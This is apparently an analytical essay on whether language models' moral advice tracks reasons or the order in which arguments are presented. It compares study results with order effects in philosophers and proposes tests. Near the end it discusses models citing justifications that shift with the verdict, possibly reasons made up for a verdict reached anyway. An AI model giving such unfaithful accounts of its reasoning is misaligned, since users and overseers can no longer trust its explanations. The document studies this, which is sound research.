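### The argument from order dependence

Suppose a model advises against buying the goods when the sweatshop argument comes last, and advises buying them when the charity argument comes last. The argument that this shows a failure to respond to reasons has four steps:

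1. The same reasons were present in both conversations.
2. The verdicts differed.
3. So something other than those reasons made the difference.
4. So the verdict does not track those reasons alone.

Tennant and colleagues compare such a model to one that gives 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3. A reader can tell from these answers that something has gone wrong, without seeing the model's working. They conclude that the model's reasoning is "demonstrably flawed", which is a stronger claim than the conclusion above.

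The first step holds if the experimenter scripts the model's replies. If the model writes its own replies, it may have raised a sound point in one conversation and not in the other, and both verdicts could then be reasonable.

An experimenter could check this by listing every consideration the model raised in either conversation, adding the full list to both, and asking again. If the verdicts now agree, the original difference probably arose because the model had thought of different considerations in each conversation. That would still be a limitation, since the order determined which reasons the model noticed, but a milder one than ignoring reasons it had noticed. If the verdicts still differ, the extra reasons in the model's replies can't explain the difference.

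Telling the model that a coin toss decided the order would show whether it treats the order itself as a reason, but the remark might also prompt it to be careful about order. A better design would add two versions, one in which the shopper says she has put her most important point last and one in which she says she has put it first. If the model treats order as information about her priorities, the recency effect should grow when she says the last point matters most, turn into primacy when she says the first does, and disappear with the coin toss. If the effect is the same in all three versions, the model isn't responding to what the order means.

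One pair of runs is not enough to establish the second step, that the verdicts differed, because random sampling can also reverse a verdict. The argument is better stated in terms of probabilities. If the model advises buying 70% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, order has an effect even if two particular runs agree.

The rest follows from the first two steps, but the word "alone" is important. Suppose the model adds up the strength of the arguments and then adds a small bonus for whichever came last. The bonus would decide some close cases, and the arguments would decide all the others. Such a model would still respond to reasons, just as a scale that reads 200 grams too high still responds to weight.

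The DeepMind results allow a rough comparison between the effects of new reasons and of argument order. For GPT-5.4 Pro, a new consideration changed the log-odds of more favourable advice by 2.9 when it supported the action and 3.4 when it opposed it. Moving the supporting argument to last place in a multi-turn conversation changed them by 0.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 1.5, 1.8 and 0.4. A new reason therefore had about six or seven times as much effect as order on GPT-5.4 Pro, and about four times as much on Claude. These ratios probably overstate how responsive the models are to reasons, because the new considerations came late in the conversation and another model had written them to change the advice. The ratios also compare estimates from separate statistical analyses. Still, they are consistent with the models responding mainly to reasons and partly to order.

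### When either verdict is permissible

The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect because the sum of 3 and 1 has one right answer, while a moral dilemma, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge, may have several defensible ones. If the reasons for and against buying are evenly balanced, neither verdict is an error, so it is hard to see how switching between them could be one.

Philosophers disagree about how common such cases are. *Beyond Rationalism* describes a rationalist view on which a person must always be able to find an answer to the question "What am I to do?", since otherwise their choice would be unintelligible. Joseph Raz rejected this view. He thought reasons often leave several options open, sometimes because the values behind them can't be measured against each other. If Raz was right, the shopper may reasonably buy the goods or leave them, and a model whose choice depends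 on order does no worse than one that chooses at random.

This objection seems right about the choice, but not about everything in a model's advice. If both options are permissible, "you shouldn't buy them" is false as a statement of what the reasons require, in either order. A model can answer "both choices are defensible, but if you want me to pick, buy the essentials" and could pick differently in another conversation without contradicting itself. But if it firmly tells one shopper to buy and another not to, it has misdescribed the case to at least one of them, and to both if the case is a tie. A flip rate doesn't distinguish these two behaviors, because it counts a change from "do part of it" to "leave part of it out" the same as a change from "do it" to "don't".

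A consistent lean toward the last argument doesn't make any single choice wrong, but unlike a coin toss, it gives influence to whoever controls the order. If the store ran the shopping assistant, it could always put the argument for buying last.

An experimenter can measure how close a case has to be before order matters by improving one of the options. Suppose the store offers to donate $20 to the charity if the shopper buys. If the model then recommends buying in both orders, order was only breaking a near-tie. If the verdict still changes with the order at $2,000, order is overriding a substantial reason. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer to the original dilemma. If Raz was right that some values can't be compared precisely, a small donation might not settle the matter for a sound reasoner either, but a large enough one should.

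Some evidence suggests that irrelevant changes matter most in close cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models 200 disputes 15 times each and calculated how much the verdicts varied, on a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all five verdicts equally common). They compared this with how often edits to the stories flipped a verdict. At a variability of about 0.05, the predicted flip rate was 15% to 25%, depending on the model. At 0.4, it was 35% to 55%.

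However, much of this increase could be noise. If a model gives one of two verdicts about 65% of the time, its variability is 0.4, and two runs disagree about 45% of the time even without an edit. The result for the steadier disputes is more worrying. A variability of 0.05 means the model gives the same verdict about 98% of the time, so noise alone would produce flips in only about 3% of cases. The edits apparently reversed many verdicts that the model would have repeated almost every time. Some of those edits added hints about who was to blame, and none changed the order of arguments, so the figures can't be applied directly to order effects. But they do suggest that the permissible-tie objection doesn't account for every reversal.

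### Order effects in professional philosophers

Few people would count as responsive to reasons if order effects ruled it out. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the Switch case, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar.

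Across all participants, Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or a similar case. Push's rating changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 45% of people rated the two actions as equally bad if they saw Push first, compared with 24% if they saw Switch first.

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long to respond, but their order effects were no smaller. Order effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had a stable opinion about them. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the actions equally rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other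 philosophers. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that expertise reduced the order effect.

These effects differ somewhat from those in the DeepMind study. The participants judged two different cases, and their rating of Switch moved toward the rating they had just given Push. That looks more like staying consistent with an earlier answer than like favouring the latest argument. Participants also answered after each case, so a novice might have learned something from the first that justified a different answer to the second. That is a poor explanation of the effect in ethicists who had known the cases for years.

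Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that order effects don't in general show that a judgment is unreliable. Deliberation, testimony, memory and perception are all sensitive to order in some way, so if we rejected every judgment that showed an order effect, we would have almost nothing left to rely on. The size and frequency of an order effect must therefore matter as well as its existence.

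Ethicists respond to moral reasons, since they can explain them, find flaws in them and change their minds because of them. If their judgments also depend on order, then order dependence is compatible with partial responsiveness to reasons in people, and presumably in models. That doesn't make order effects harmless in either. A model's advice to a shopper is no better founded because a philosopher might have made the same mistake, and a popular model can repeat the same bias in millions of conversations.

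### Why a consistent model may be a poor judge

A model that always recommends buying would show no order effect, but it would also recommend buying goods it had been told were poisonous. Evaluators therefore need to pair order tests with tests of whether the model responds to reasons that should matter. The table shows four hypothetical models with different combinations of order dependence and responsiveness to reasons.

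| | Order makes little difference | Order makes a large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant reasons make a large difference | Steady judge: gives the same advice in either order, and changes it when a strong new argument comes up | Swayed judge: changes its advice for strong arguments, but favours the last one when the case is close |
| Relevant reasons make little difference | Fixed rule: recommends buying whatever the shopper says | Echo: recommends whatever the last message favoured, however bad the argument |

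An order test alone can't distinguish the steady judge from the fixed rule, or the swayed judge from the echo. An experimenter could separate them by running both orders with and without a strong new argument for buying, such as that the workers have asked customers not to boycott the store. Suppose that a model recommends buying 30% and 70% of the time in the two orders without the new argument, and 76% and 95% with it. This model is a swayed judge, because the argument adds about 35 points on average but the order still makes a difference of 19 points, down from 40. An echo would stay near 30% and 70% unless the new argument came last, and it would move just as much if the last thing it read was the irrelevant remark that the goods come in cheerful colours.

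By this standard, the models in the DeepMind study were closest to swayed judges, because their advice changed with relevant considerations and hardly at all with remarks about the weather. Claude was the least responsive, especially to reasons for acting in the AI-agent dilemmas. To check whether the type of consideration was responsible, Tennant and colleagues introduced a new person with a stake in the outcome instead of a practical constraint, and Claude responded in much the same way. Claude's lack of movement alone doesn't show whether it has a blind spot or a justified reluctance to recommend risky actions.

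A model's average responsiveness to reasons can hide blind spots. Todd and Tognazzini's objection to Fischer and Ravizza describes a man, Tony, who recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but can't recognise this about yours. He responds to reasons in nearly every situation, but not to your pain when he slaps you. Similarly, a model could respond well to most reasons but give no weight to harm suffered by workers abroad. It would seem steady on average and still give the shopper bad advice, whatever order the reasons came in. A good test would vary the kind of reason as well as its strength.

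Too much consistency can suggest that a model is not responding to reasons. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' moral explanations using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The models' profiles were nearly identical across six different dilemmas and three types of prompt, whereas people's reasoning varies more with the situation. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. The paper suggests that the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners. That may be true, but Kohlberg's stages describe the type of argument, not its content, so a careful reasoner could appeal to principles in all six dilemmas while weighing different facts in each.

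### What different patterns would suggest

A small, steady pull toward the last argument should matter mainly in close cases. If it adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a model recommends buying, a 50% chance of that recommendation rises to 62%, but a 95% chance rises only to 97%. Such a model responds to reasons with a slight bias, and averaging over orders or reporting that the case is close would prevent most of the harm.

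Reversing a firm verdict, say from 95% to 5%, requires a change of 5.9 in log-odds, about twelve times as large. A slight preference for the last argument couldn't cause that, so the order must have changed something bigger, such as how the model interpreted an argument or which considerations it noticed. This conclusion follows only if the original verdict reflected a strong view. As Huang's formula for forced choices showed, some models give nearly the same answer every time even when they lean only slightly toward it. Separate ratings of the two options, or the donation test, would show how strong the model's view was.

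Residue after someone has answered a reason is a different kind of failure, because the model is responding to a reason that no longer applies. Suppose the shopper explains that the newspaper confused the store with another company, and the model still advises against buying. One can ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the store sells sweatshop goods. If it answers yes, it hasn't recognised that the correction removes the reason, which is a failure of receptivity. If it answers no but cites no other objection to buying, it has recognised the correction and failed to act on it, which is a failure of reactivity. GPT-5 mini's behaviour on the logic puzzles looks more like a failure of reactivity, because it usually labelled a defeating fact correctly and then kept its answer. A small residue may be neither failure if the model has grounds to doubt the correction.

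Justifications that change with the verdict are harder to interpret. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe a man who questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models first said that nobody was at fault. When the story ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question about whether he was in the wrong, three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and Qwen2.5 called him "judgmental and unsupportive". His self-assurance might be weak evidence about his character, but the models' explanations were about his conduct toward his girlfriend, which was the same in both versions.

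Something similar happens in people. In the 2015 boxcar study, some participants saw the Push case and others saw one in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Both cases use a death as a means of saving others, so the difference between them is irrelevant to the principle that causing a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers who had seen Push endorsed the principle, compared with 50% of those who had seen the trapdoor. Those who saw Push may have adopted the principle partly because it seemed to explain a reaction that actually came from the physical contact.

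Suppose a model hears the same two arguments in different orders. It cites the workers' conditions as decisive when it advises against buying, and the charity's needs when it advises buying. Neither explanation is complete, because neither mentions the order, but an incomplete explanation is not necessarily made up. The order could have led the model to give more weight to the workers' conditions, and that weight could then have produced the verdict. The model would then be reporting a real cause but leaving out the effect of the order.

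Deleting the cited argument would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model cites the workers' conditions as its deciding reason, the experimenter can remove every mention of them, including from the model's own replies, and ask again. If the model then recommends buying, it was probably relying on that argument. If it still advises against buying, but now on the grounds that cheap goods are wasteful, it was probably generating reasons for a verdict it would have given anyway.
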